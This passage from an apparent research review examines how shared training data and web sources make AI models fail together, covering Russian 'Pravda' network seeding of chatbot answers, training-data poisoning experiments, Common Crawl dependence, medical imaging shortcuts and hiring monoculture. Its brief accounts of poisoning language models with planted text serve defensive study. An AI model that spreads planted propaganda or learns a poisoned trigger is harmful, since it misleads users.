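*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the method and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Its own test, in April 2025, collected 416 answers from four chatbots to 13 prompts. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had not covered. The study therefore attributes the citations to "data voids", topics on which there is little reliable information.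 But a network that publishes millions of articles may be well placed to fill such voids, so the two explanations are compatible.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models on topics chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%, though Claude added a warning or contradicted the claim more often than Mistral. The similar rates show that models from different developers can be vulnerable to the same gap in reporting, although GDI did not count how often both failed on the same question.

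In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants to ordinary election questions during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The assistants cited such sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot easily explain the pattern.

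Most of this evidence concerns pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web when it answers, so it does not show that the network has changed what models learn in training, though the network may still do so. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure is a tiny fraction of an archive that adds some two billion items a month, but it is far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, because those documents all taught one narrow response, whereas other writing on the same subject can offset the effect of ordinary propaganda.

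Archived pages also don't necessarily reach a model. DFRLab gave a large Llama model the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which the archive had copied at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not properly test for Pravda, because most of its articles are newer than the model.

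If models pick up false stories mainly through search, giving them different training data will do little to stop them from repeating the same ones. They would also need to search different sources or get better at judging the sources they find.

### One inspected dataset or many unchecked ones

Checking data is expensive, and a small developer may not be able to do it well. This is a serious argument for sharing datasets. If everyone uses one dataset, experts can inspect it thoroughly, and removing a fault protects every model trained on it afterwards. Developers who gather their own data may each have to find the same fault.

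Suppose three models train on one shared dataset, and inspection reduces the chance that it contains harmful planted text from 2% to 0.2%. Compared with training each model on a separate, unchecked dataset, the average number of affected models falls by 90%. But all three models are affected together 0.2% of the time instead of 0.0008%, or 250 times as often.

That comparison overstates the safety of the separate datasets if they all draw on the same web. If half of each dataset's 2% risk comes from text that reaches all three, then all three will be affected at least 1% of the time, and the inspected dataset is safer by both measures.

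Nobody seems to have tested this choice directly, but some evidence suggests that central checks can work. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten image datasets, six adopted checks that let users confirm they have received the original images. Each check protects everyone who uses it when downloading the dataset. *TildeOpen LLM*'s developers instead removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their own training data, which protects only their model and those built from it. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl itself, partly because smaller developers are less likely to filter it carefully.

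The most widely shared data is often poorly inspected. Common Crawl deliberately leaves harmful material in, and three large image datasets released after Carlini and colleagues' warning still lacked the recommended checks. A popular dataset is also a more attractive target because one successful attack reaches more models.

Inspection can miss problems, too. A person reading the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have found no German, and a test model trained only on the suspect lists would have seemed normal. Standard tests of the finished model may also miss problems. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change. Checking the model's answers against a database of medical knowledge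 caught about 92% of the harmful ones.

Developers could get some of the benefit of central inspection without all training on the same data. They could share lists of known propaganda sites, planted passages and faulty records, and each remove these from its own collection. This would help most with text that has already spread widely and less with faults unique to one developer's data, but those faults are also less likely to affect everyone.

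## Practical limits on diversifying training data

Many developers of language models get most of their text from the Common Crawl web archive, which is run by a small California nonprofit. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data came from the archive. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright, Common Crawl put its share at 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all the world's large language models. Outsiders cannot check this, because many companies keep their data secret. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, but these visit the same web.

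Common Crawl still dominates where developers publish their data. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes models whose developers reused the data mix made for Olmo 3, another family of open models. Common Crawl supplies 76% of that mix.

Because Common Crawl leaves most of the cleaning to its users, many developers use a version that someone else has already filtered. Baack found that they keep reusing the same few versions. Some of these versions are themselves built from other filtered datasets. *Zyda-2* (2024), for example, combines four existing datasets, all drawn wholly or partly from Common Crawl.

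Researchers have good reason to reuse data because it lets them compare results. The BigScience project included a filtered part of Common Crawl in the training dataset it assembled in 2021–22, partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models. Researchers in smaller fields also reuse data. In research on how students learn, 116 of the 172 open datasets in use came from earlier publications, according to *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026). *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that researchers have used one diabetes dataset thousands of times as a practice problem.

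### The supply of text is finite

The current version of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the web pages that search engines index held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too low in quality to use, but developers can train on the good parts several times. Allowing for both, the paper estimates the useful supply at about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training a single model would use the whole supply in about 2028, though this could happen anywhere from 2026 to 2032.

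That forecast assumes that every developer can use the same text. If ten developers divided it equally, each would have only 40 trillion tokens and would reach the limit about 2.6 years earlier (log 10 / log 2.4), in about 2025. By then, Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*).

Training on the same text repeatedly makes up for some of the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which repeating text, or adding computer code, compensated for losing up to 75% of the text. But repetition doesn't help a model learn a fact that appears only in another developer's share.

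The shortage is much worse in most other languages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combined seven public collections of Arabic text and removed low-quality text and duplicates. That left 178 billion tokens, less than 2% of what the largest models were using in 2024. Dividing those tokens among several developers would leave each with very little.

### Websites are closing their doors

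Most website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may read. Crawlers can ignore the file, but studies have found that those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl follow it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular datasets made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' text came from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, this share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Many more sites forbid some uses of their text in their terms of service, though most crawlers do not read these.

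*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) gives a later count, covering the million most visited websites. It measures the share of sites rather than the share of text, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Websites | Share blocking OpenAI's training crawler, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
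| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |

Reliable journalism has become scarcer in training data. In FineWeb, the share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

The restrictions can also make developers more dependent on existing datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. A new developer that obeys robots.txt could not collect this text itself but can still download the old dataset.

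Some restrictions, however, make developers' data differ more. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers, but block others. Websites are also stricter with some companies than with others. In April 2024, sites with 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources blocked OpenAI, while sites with only 4.1% blocked Meta.

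Few developers can afford many licensing agreements for training text. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Developers who use the text without permission risk copyright lawsuits, which could lead to damages on a similar scale.

The data least like the public web is often private. Common Crawl omits pages that require a login, including much of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Bank records and private messages would add even more variety, but a developer usually cannot collect them without the consent of the people involved.

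### New data can make a model worse

Adding a new data source can lower a model's accuracy. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using images from either one hospital dataset or two. They tested every model on four groups, the sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals, and recorded its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second dataset lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from the hospital that supplied the new images.

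Adding images from a second hospital can make a model miss cases of a disease. One explanation is that diseases are more common in some datasets than in others, so a model can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC dataset and 1.3% of those in the NIH dataset. If a certain faint shadow were ten times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it, a well-calibrated model trained only on MIMIC would give any patient with the shadow a 42% chance of pneumonia. A model trained on both datasets could learn to recognise where an image came from. If it did, it would still give a MIMIC patient with the shadow a 42% chance, but would give an NIH patient with the shadow only 12%. If doctors follow up every result above 20%, the model trained on both datasets would miss an NIH patient with pneumonia whom the MIMIC-only model would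 have caught.

The 12% estimate is correct on average because pneumonia is rarer in the NIH images. Overall accuracy may therefore rise while the model misses more of the sick patients at one hospital.

The experiments support this explanation. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients the clue classified correctly and fell for those it misclassified. The clue is also easy for a model to find. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels was enough for one to tell two of the datasets from the other two almost perfectly.

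Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients' images from one dataset until the disease was equally common in both. This improved 45 of the 47 models that adding the second dataset had harmed, but only 33 of those 45 did better than a model trained on one hospital's data. If several vendors combined the same two datasets, their models could all learn the same clue and miss the same patients, although the researchers did not test this.

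Adding data from very different sources may carry the greatest risk of making a model less accurate. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care and scored each model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A hospital that cares only about its own model's accuracy would choose the similar data, which is the least likely to make that model's errors differ from those of other hospitals' models.

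In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of the image model CLIP on six collections of captioned pictures from the web. They measured robustness, meaning how well accuracy held up on unfamiliar images such as sketches. No collection was best for every kind of image. A model trained on a mixture of two collections was more robust than one trained on the worse of the two but less robust than one trained on the better, even when the mixture contained twice as many pictures.

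Training separate models and averaging their outputs equally gave about the same robustness as training one model on the mixed data. But with separate models, a buyer can use the best one for each kind of image, if they know which one that is.

Mixing can still be the better choice for a general-purpose model. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained small language models on seven datasets made from Common Crawl, separately and mixed, using the same amount of text each time. The model trained on the mixture made the best predictions on two outside collections of text. On text from any one of the seven datasets, though, the model trained only on that dataset did better.

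### Different names, same documents

Two developers may choose different datasets and still train on the same pages. Alrashed and Orabona found that over 40% of the tokens in the major Arabic web collections were duplicates of text in another collection. After they removed duplicates across all seven collections, five retained only 53–65% of their documents. A collection made from PDF files retained 98.5%, which suggests that adding a different kind of document provides more new text than collecting the same web pages again. These rates depend partly on the order of processing, because the method keeps only the first copy of each document.

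There was less duplication in English. The makers of *Zyda-2* removed about 11% of the tokens when they combined their four datasets.

Such counts can miss a lot of shared content. Alrashed and Orabona treated two documents as duplicates only if they were about 80% similar, measured by the short strings of characters they shared. Two news articles that rewrite the same mistaken press release would usually count as different documents. Datasets with few identical pages can also draw on the same publishers. Longpre and colleagues found that 10.1 million of the 15.9 million web domains in C4 (64%) also appear in both RefinedWeb and Dolma.

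Developers also copy one another's filters. *DataComp-LM* (2024) adopted RefinedWeb's rules for discarding low-quality pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) followed the steps in *DataComp-LM* with a few small changes, and discarded 85% of about 250 billion documents. If a rule wrongly removes a certain kind of page, every dataset made with that rule will lack pages of that kind.

These losses affect some groups more than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that some common quality filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Baack describes how C4's makers removed pages containing any word on a list meant to catch pornography, which also removed harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people. Two developers could use entirely different crawls and still lose text from the same communities if they applied similar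 filters.

A selection method that helps one developer may also make everyone's data more alike. Alrashed and Orabona propose keeping only documents that appear in at least two collections, on the theory that text kept by several teams is probably good. A model trained on Arabic text selected this way scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single collection. But if every developer did this, they would all discard the unusual documents that only one team had kept. Some of those documents are valuable, since the best single collection was also among the collections with the most text that the others lacked.

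### Learning from the same model

Developers can get around the shortage of human text by training on synthetic data, but this risks model collapse. Distillation can also train separate models on the outputs of the same teacher model, so that they all learn its mistakes.

Suppose a teacher model gets 5% of questions wrong. Three companies train models on its answers, and each model picks up 80% of the teacher's mistakes, independently of the other two. Each also makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its error rate to 5%. All three models will fail together on about 2.6% of questions (0.05 × 0.8³), about 200 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding different human text to each company's data will help only if it corrects the mistakes the models picked up from the teacher.

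Mansour and Heckel asked well-known models to answer a public set of prompts, then trained a classifier to tell the models' answers apart. The classifier had unusual difficulty distinguishing the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o from those of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a sign that DeepSeek's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. The test compared how the models wrote, so it does not show whether they make the same mistakes.

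A model can also pass on traits of its own training data. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to recognise which dataset a text came from. The classifier could then identify which dataset a language model had been trained on from the model's output alone. A company that trains its own model on such output therefore picks up some traits of a dataset it may never have seen.

Other models select human writing or transcribe human speech. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated half a million passages for educational value, and a second model, trained on those ratings, scored the rest. If the first model undervalued a subject, anyone who uses the dataset will have less text about it. Kandpal and colleagues kept synthetic text out of their collection because its legal status was unclear, but they used a speech recognition model to transcribe 470,000 hours of video. Any name that the model regularly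 failed to recognise will be wrong throughout the transcripts.

### What a diversity score measures

Organisations would find it easier to diversify if they could measure how varied their data is. One simple score, borrowed from ecology and economics, is the effective number of sources,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is one source's share of the data. Ten equal sources score 10. The Olmo 3 mix has six named sources, including scientific PDFs, computer code and Wikipedia, but because Common Crawl makes up 76% of it, the score is only about 1.7.

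This score depends on what counts as a source. If the developers had listed Common Crawl as 96 equal batches of pages, the same documents would score about 33.

Comparing the text itself avoids this problem but can exaggerate small differences. Mansour and Heckel's classifier correctly identified whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, although all three are filtered versions of Common Crawl. Much of the difference was in layout, and features such as line breaks are unlikely to affect which medical questions a model gets wrong. In a test with only C4 and FineWeb, removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting reduced accuracy from 87% to 72%.

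Shen and colleagues tested whether such scores predict how well a model will work at another hospital. The best score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict the change.

None of these tests counted joint failures. Archives of skin photographs from different countries, clinics and cameras could get a high diversity score even if they all lacked the same rare tumour.

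### Attempts to build alternatives

The Common Pile is a recent attempt to train language models without relying mainly on ordinary web pages. Kandpal and colleagues collected about eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. The text comes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, old books, parliamentary debates and computer code. An earlier collection with similar rules had 0.85 terabytes.

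When small models were trained in the same way on several datasets, the one trained on FineWeb did best on most tests, but the one trained on the Common Pile did best on school science and academic knowledge. The Common Pile model did clearly worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat web-trained models that had a similar amount of training on more than half of the tests. They trained the second on two trillion tokens but had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. It was competitive with similar models from 2023 and 2024, but Qwen3 8B, trained on 18 times as many tokens, was better on most tests.

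These models have different strengths from web-trained ones, so they may also make different mistakes. Nobody seems to have checked, although the Comma models are public and researchers could compare their mistakes with those of web-trained models.

The Common Pile also overlaps with the usual sources of training data more than it may appear to. Kandpal and colleagues took part of it from openly licensed pages in 52 Common Crawl snapshots and cleaned those pages with a filter adapted from *DataComp-LM*. Other parts, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, are already in many developers' training data. A Comma model may therefore differ from its rivals mainly in what its training data leaves out.

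Collections in other languages vary in how much they add. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) starts from Common Crawl and describes another large Portuguese collection assembled from existing datasets. By contrast, about nine in ten documents in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, had no close match in three general German datasets. Specialised collections like this could be useful additions, but training a model on different documents does not guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

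### Which limits are easing?

The limits on the quantity of data are partly temporary, since developers keep finding new data and better ways to use it. Scientific PDFs already make up about 14% of the Olmo 3 mix. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images and video on the web are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion tokens, several times the useful supply of text. The feared decline in educational material has not appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text that met the standard for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

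The share of websites that block AI crawlers kept growing through 2025, and the tools for negotiating access remain crude. A publisher that uses robots.txt to keep out commercial AI companies often blocks archives and researchers too, according to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes replacing robots.txt with a system of consent and payment. Such a system could make more text available for training, but the companies with the most money would benefit first.

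Developers copy one another's data and show little sign of stopping, because it saves money and makes results comparable. New data will not make their datasets more different if they all add the same data.

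## Broader and different datasets in medicine

Medical AI relies heavily on patients from a few places. MIMIC, a widely used database of intensive care records, comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Even research on training models across several hospitals often uses it. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these studies only simulate several hospitals with data from one. Dementia researchers similarly depend on one collection of brain scans, ADNI. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging* (2025) found that 17 of the 30 studies using public data used ADNI.

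Most medical models, however, are not built from a shared public dataset. In the same review, 70% of studies used private or local data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reports that developers built only 16% of 390 clinical models from open registries.

Separate datasets can still have the same gaps. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz found in 2020 that 56 studies of deep learning in medicine included no patients from 34 US states, a figure cited in *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) found similar gaps internationally. Of 164 studies that gave their patients' location, 29% used patients from China and 19% used patients from the United States, mostly from affluent areas, and none included patients from a low-income country. A poor rural patient may therefore be unlike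 anyone in any vendor's data, even if the vendors share no records.

### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Training on data from more hospitals should fill some of these gaps. But a model trained on several hospitals' images can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, as happened in Compton and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how strong this clue can be in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the researchers also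 labelled those images more liberally.

As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images in the NIH and Mount Sinai collections came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

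A separate model, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left from right. Removing the marker would not have solved the problem, because most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then trained pneumonia models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives each model's AUC on new images.

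| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both hospitals scored far better on the mixed test. But when tested within either hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital's data alone. Much of the apparent gain must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

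The model trained on both hospitals' images also did best in Indiana, which supplied no training images, so adding a second hospital may really have helped. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the model's true score there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

To isolate the effect of the clue, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. If several vendors trained models on such an unbalanced dataset, they could all report excellent results, and their models could then fail on many of the same patients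 at a new hospital.

### What more hospitals add

Burkhart and colleagues tested whether training on data from more hospitals improves predictions, using 122,251 intensive care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess (the source of the MIMIC data). Their models used the first 24 hours of a patient's record to predict 12 later events, such as death or the need for a ventilator. One kind of model was first trained to predict the next entry in a record, as a language model predicts the next word, and the other was a conventional set of decision trees. The table shows average AUC.

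| Training data | Next-entry model | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own records | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| One other hospital's records | 0.785 | 0.715 |
| All three hospitals' records | 0.816 | 0.795 |

A hospital with plenty of its own records gained very little from pooling. A hospital that used a model from elsewhere lost accuracy, and the loss was about three times as large with decision trees.

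Every hospital in that pooled test had contributed training data, so the test does not show how the pooled model would perform at other hospitals. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (2025), a study of epilepsy diagnosis in low-resource settings, tested this by leaving one site out of training. As the researchers added training sites, accuracy fell somewhat at the sites already included and rose at the site left out, until the two were nearly equal. Results were less encouraging in *ActiTect* (2026), which screens for a sleep disorder. A model trained at several centres had about the same AUC on outside data as one trained at a single centre, and slightly lower accuracy on another measure.

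Pooling can also reduce the information available to a model. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four American medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work. There was good reason to pool, since the AUC of one model trained only at Stanford fell from 0.838 to 0.738 at a hospital in North Carolina. But one of the four centres had not supplied vital signs such as blood pressure, so the researchers left these out for all four. If a vital sign would have revealed that a patient's infection was resistant, the pooled model will lack that information at every hospital that uses it.

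### Training without moving the records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling records. Federated learning trains one model across hospitals while each keeps its own records. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns only the model's parameters. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends the result back for another round.

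In Burkhart and colleagues' experiment, five to ten rounds of federated training gave nearly all the benefit. The best federated method came within 0.02 AUC of pooling the records. But pooling itself had added little, and the federated model was no better than one trained on all of a hospital's own records. The federated model was most useful to hospitals with little data, and a hospital's own model generally matched it once trained on a few thousand patients.

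Federated learning still requires hospitals to agree on what their records mean. Experts had to convert all three hospitals' data to a common format. The researchers also took the model's vocabulary, including the cut-off points for high and low laboratory results, from MIMIC and applied it to the other two hospitals. Large hospitals can also dominate the average. If hospitals were weighted by number of patients, Northwestern would account for 54% of it.

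Federated learning makes one model's training data more diverse, but every hospital ends up with that same model, which is the bigger problem for correlated failure. Burkhart and colleagues suggest letting each hospital continue training the shared model on its own patients or keep some parameters of its own. They propose this to improve accuracy, but it might also make the hospitals' errors less alike.

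### Documenting who is in the data

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, tries to make the gaps in datasets visible. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen cover what dataset compilers should document, including where the data came from, how they selected it, which groups are missing and why, and any known bias in the measurements. The other 11 are meant to help developers find and reduce bias in the products they build.

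The documentation recommendations set no minimum level of diversity. A dataset from one wealthy city could meet all 18 if this limitation was clearly documented. The recommendations are also not binding, although a funder or regulator could require them.

The 18 recommendations could still help a hospital choose between vendors. They call for documentation of any earlier datasets used to build a new one, and for a permanent identifier for every dataset. If vendors disclosed those identifiers, a hospital could find out whether two products were trained on the same images. But none of the recommendations covers how many other products already use a dataset, which a hospital would need to know to judge the risk of correlated failure.

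### When every vendor has the better dataset

If these efforts succeed and every vendor trains on the same large, well-documented dataset from many hospitals, their products' errors could become more or less correlated. The outcome probably depends on whether the errors come from the habits of particular hospitals or from habits that all hospitals share.

A broad dataset can weaken the first sort of clue, such as Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, especially if its compilers balance disease rates between hospitals. It does little about the second. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A model may learn to detect the tube, and then miss patients who have just arrived and don't have one yet. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, a model trained on images from fifty hospitals could make the same mistake as a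 model trained on images from one. Alderman and colleagues also describe devices that overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Data from additional hospitals that use such devices would contain the same error.

If vendors switch to one broad dataset, each model could miss fewer patients, but more patients could be missed by every model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 30 have no chest tube yet, and every vendor's model misses them. When three vendors each train on a different hospital's images, each model also misses 100 of the other patients, independently of the other models. Each model therefore misses 130 patients, and about 31 patients are missed by all three. If the vendors all train on one broad dataset instead, each model might miss only 20 of the other patients, but they would be the same 20. Each model would then miss 50 patients in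 total, and all three would miss the same 50.

The errors become much more correlated, with the ratio of observed to expected joint failures rising from about 14 to 400. Most patients are still better off, because only one hospital's software will ever examine their X-ray. The exceptions are the roughly 19 additional patients whom a second or third opinion would no longer help. Adding X-rays from before treatment would help both groups more than adding another fifty hospitals of the usual kind, and it would work even if every vendor used the same images.

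### Do medical products miss the same patients?

No one seems to have tested this question directly, either for commercial products or for medical foundation models. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, noting that it has a different structure from the markets they study. Burkhart and colleagues already have most of what such a test needs, since they ran models from three hospitals on the same patients. They could count the patients whom all three models got wrong, then do the same for three models trained separately on the pooled records.

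Studies that compare commercial products on the same patients mostly report each product's accuracy. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) ran two products on 1,707 X-rays. One found more fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms about them. This does not show that the products miss different patients, because one vendor may have set its product to flag abnormalities more readily.

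*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested four programs that predict future breast cancer, using 112,621 British mammograms that doctors had judged clear. A cancer diagnosis followed 1,225 of these mammograms within five years. The 4% of mammograms that each program rated riskiest included between 10% and 20% of those cases, and many cases were in only one program's top 4%. This suggests that using several programs could find more cancers.

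Even so, between 36% and 80% of the cases must have been on none of the four lists, depending on how much the lists overlapped. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 49%. Many of these cancers may not yet have existed when the women had their mammograms, so leaving them off the lists was not always a mistake.

The four programs learned from different data. Mirai used mammograms from a single Boston hospital, while two others used national screening data. The published results can't be used to check whether more similar data led to more similar errors, because Rothwell and colleagues had agreed with the companies not to reveal which results belonged to which program.

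In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) used 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital to test three products that look for bleeding in the brain. The products' false alarms had different causes. In 85 of its 110 false findings, one product mistook a normal membrane between the two halves of the brain, or a nearby vein, for a bleed. The other two made that mistake only seven times each. All three vendors had trained on scans from several institutions, so products trained on broad data do not always raise the same false alarms.

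Missed bleeds matter more, but Järlevi and colleagues do not report how many bleeds all three products missed. The products missed 68, 64 and 17 of the 176 confirmed bleeds. At least one of the first two products caught two or more of the 17 that the third missed, so all three missed at most 15 of the same bleeds. If their errors were independent, that number would be about two.

Their method could not have found every joint failure. If all three products and both of the hospital's radiologists called a scan clear, the researchers counted it as clear without checking it again. There were 3,517 such scans. If eight of them contained a bleed that everyone had missed, a random sample of 1,000 scans to re-examine would have a 93% chance of including at least one of the eight.

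## Variety among hiring algorithms

When the number of jobs is fixed, making employers' decisions less alike changes who is hired but not how many people are hired. Employers, strong applicants and weak applicants may each gain or lose.

### When the better ranking leaves both employers worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can be worse off sharing a ranking, even if it is more accurate than any they could produce alone. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

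Suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many equally ordinary ones. A vendor's ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 85% of the time. Each firm's own ranking does so 70% of the time, independently of the other's. When a ranking misses this candidate, it puts them so far down the list that neither firm reaches them. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 85% of the time. If each uses its own, the second firm can still find the candidate when the first misses them, so one of them makes the hire 91% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7).

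Both firms will still choose the vendor. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses the vendor | Rival does its own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the vendor | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| Firm does its own ranking | 40.3% | 45.5% |

Each firm does better with the vendor, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose the vendor and end up with a 42.5% chance each, when they could have had 45.5%.

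This happens only if the vendor's advantage is modest. In the example, its ranking has to find the outstanding candidate between about 82% and 91% of the time. Below that range, one of the firms would do better with its own ranking, and above it, both firms gain from sharing.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a level of accuracy always exists if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. And the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others do not. In one of these others, sharing a ranking has no effect beyond that of its accuracy. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate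 one of its own.

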